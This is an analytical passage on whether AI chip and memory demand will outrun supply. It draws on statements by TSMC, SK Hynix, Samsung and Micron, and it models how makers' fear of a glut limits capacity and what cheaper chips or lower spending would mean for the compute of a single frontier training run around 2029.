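TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster". He had asked the large cloud companies for evidence and was satisfied that AI was helping their businesses. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether it would dip before then, according to TSMC. By October TSMC had sent teams to inspect American data centres and their power supply. It saw no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

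SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new plants early, open their clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). This limits its losses in a glut, since the machines are a large part of a plant's cost. It also lets SK Hynix respond to a shortage without waiting for a new building. The company argues that more plants don't necessarily mean more supply, because newer memory needs more processing and finer circuits bring smaller gains than before.

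SK Hynix's HBM orders are more than double its supply, but this doesn't rule out a glut because customers could be asking more than one maker for the same memory. If every customer asked two makers, total orders would be twice the real need. SK Hynix says the volumes it is negotiating reflect actual purchasing plans.

Samsung executives argued in November that earlier booms ended in overcapacity because makers invested speculatively, whereas today's spending responds to actual demand. Micron had commitments for the vast majority of its 2027 HBM and expected that demand would still exceed supply in 2028. None of the four companies forecast a glut, but their cautious building plans suggest they take the risk seriously.

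### How fear of a glut limits capacity

A simple model shows why a careful maker leaves customers short. Let k be the cost of owning one more unit of capacity, m what it earns when in use, and P the chance that customers will need it. The maker adds the unit if

P × m > k,

and stops building when P has fallen to k/m. The last unit is needed only when demand exceeds all the other capacity, so P is also roughly the chance of a shortage. If a unit costs 30 and earns 40, the maker stops building when that chance is 75%. If it earns 60, the maker continues until the chance is 50%.

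Memory makers' current profits would therefore justify building many new plants if those profits were sure to last. But the makers have to decide based on the margin they expect when a plant opens, which their new plants will help lower.

A deposit shifts part of the risk to the customer, so the maker builds somewhat more. If the customer forfeits a deposit of 10 when it leaves the capacity idle, the maker in the first example breaks even when 40P + 10(1 − P) = 30, or P = 67%.

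This caution can have only a modest effect on a training run. If makers' plans for 2028 and 2029 are each 10% smaller, the stock of chips at the end of 2029 is about 7% smaller, because chips sold in those two years make up about two thirds of it.

### What a glut would do to one training run

Cheaper chips would let a developer with money take a larger share of the stock. At the $5,000 per H100e projected for mid-2029, $100 billion buys 20 million H100e, or 5% of the middle estimate of the stock. Newman reads SemiAnalysis as having cut its price estimate for Feynman Next, a future Nvidia chip, by 38%. If chip prices in general fell 38% below the projection, the same money would buy 32 million H100e, or 8% of the stock. A 130-day run on all of them would perform 2.9e29 FLOP instead of 1.8e29. The developer could also rent installed chips cheaply from struggling neoclouds.

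But the developer still needs the $100 billion. If AI revenue disappoints, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose income and investment just as chips became cheap. Google and Meta would be better placed to buy because they have large advertising profits. Long contracts can also keep a developer paying the old prices.

A fall in spending makes the world's stock smaller, which counteracts the gain in share. The next table starts with 126 million H100e sold by the end of 2027, 76 million of them in 2027, and assumes that performance per dollar improves 30% a year. In the last row, spending halves in 2028 and stays at that level in 2029.

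| Spending on accelerators after 2027 | Sold in 2028 (million H100e) | Sold in 2029 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2029 (million H100e) | Run on 10% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to buy all planned output | 103–114 | 139–171 | 370–410 | 3.3–3.7e29 FLOP |
| Flat | 99 | 128 | 350 | 3.2e29 FLOP |
| Halved | 49 | 64 | 240 | 2.2e29 FLOP |

Flat spending hardly lowers the ceiling, which fits Epoch AI's view that the stock can grow for years without higher spending. Halving spending lowers the ceiling by 35% to 40%, and to make up for that, a developer would need about 16% of the stock instead of 10%. The loss would be smaller if the glut pushed prices down. With prices 38% lower, even halved spending would leave a stock of about 310 million H100e.

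A glut's effect on the 2030 run would also depend on when it began. A glut starting in 2027 could delay machines for fabs due to open in 2028 and 2029, and makers could still cancel packaging lines meant to supply the run. One starting in late 2029 would come too late to remove many chips from the run, and the developer could buy or rent them cheaply. If makers then cancelled fabs, capacity would be lower from about 2032 onward.
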